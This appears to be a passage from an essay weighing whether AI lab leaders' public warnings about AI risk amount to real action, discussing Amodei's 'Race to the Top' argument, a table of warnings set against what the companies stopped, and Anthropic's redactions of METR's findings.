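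Hinton told the New York Times that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that if he hadn't done the work, somebody else would have. Amodei makes a more careful version of the argument, writing that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" and describes a "Race to the Top" in which a careful company attracts staff and customers, pushing its rivals to be careful too. This argument treats the danger of AI as a reason for careful people to build it, and people who want to build AI have an obvious motive to find the argument persuasive.

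Amodei's prediction that rivals will imitate a safer company may still be correct. OpenAI promised to admit outside evaluators on the same day Anthropic did, which is the kind of imitation he describes. He also admits that a company has more influence when it leads and that leading speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that this encourages rivals to compete on speed as well as safety, and he considers Anthropic's safety standard far too low to justify the extra speed. Nobody has measured which effect is larger. Sharma and Monalisa add in *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?* that every company can use the same reasoning to regard itself as responsible while the race as a whole remains irresponsible.

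What the warnings have asked for gives some indication of whether they are a substitute for action.

| Date | Warning | Request | What the companies stopped at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Open letter on a pause | No training beyond GPT-4 for six months | Nothing |
| May 2023 | Extinction statement | Treat the risk as a global priority | Nothing |
| July 2026 | "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Develop the tools to slow down | Nothing |
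| September 2026 | Amodei's first essay | Outside evaluators, then agreed limits on speed | Nothing |
| November 2026 | Amodei's second essay | Laws with mandatory tests and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to build the next | Anthropic's next pretraining run for at least six weeks, and its general releases of new frontier models |

The laboratory heads' requests became more specific and would cost their own companies more. Purely defensive warnings would have stayed as vague as the one from May 2023. Amodei defends the wait by arguing that the pause proposed in 2023 "made little sense", because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. That argument is reasonable for laboratory experiments, but it does not cover the evaluators, audits and laws he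 now wants, which companies and legislators could have started on in 2023 without better models. The group at Villa Serbelloni made the same mistake in 1972.

Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He does not say what would convince him, which makes the promise easy to keep. His proposed law would be harder to evade, because a regulator could block the training or use of a model that lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its makers believed.

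A company risks little by supporting a law that is unlikely to pass. ExxonMobil has publicly supported a carbon tax since 2009. In 2021 reporters working for Greenpeace secretly filmed one of its lobbyists, who said that such a tax would never happen and that supporting it gave the company a talking point. The company's chief executive disowned the remarks. Because the president has dismissed the idea of slowing down, Altman and Musk could endorse it in September with little risk of being held to it. Anthropic's delay is better evidence than either endorsement because it took effect without a law.

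The companies also still control most of the evidence. Amodei concedes that although Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, reads this as an admission that a long report may be incomplete. Anthropic removed a great deal from METR's findings before METR published them in November. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, explained in a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details of what was speeding up the work were commercially sensitive and would show others how to go faster. He accepted that the cuts made it harder for outsiders to check METR's conclusions. Both reasons are plausible, but only people inside the company can tell how much of the missing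 text each one explains.
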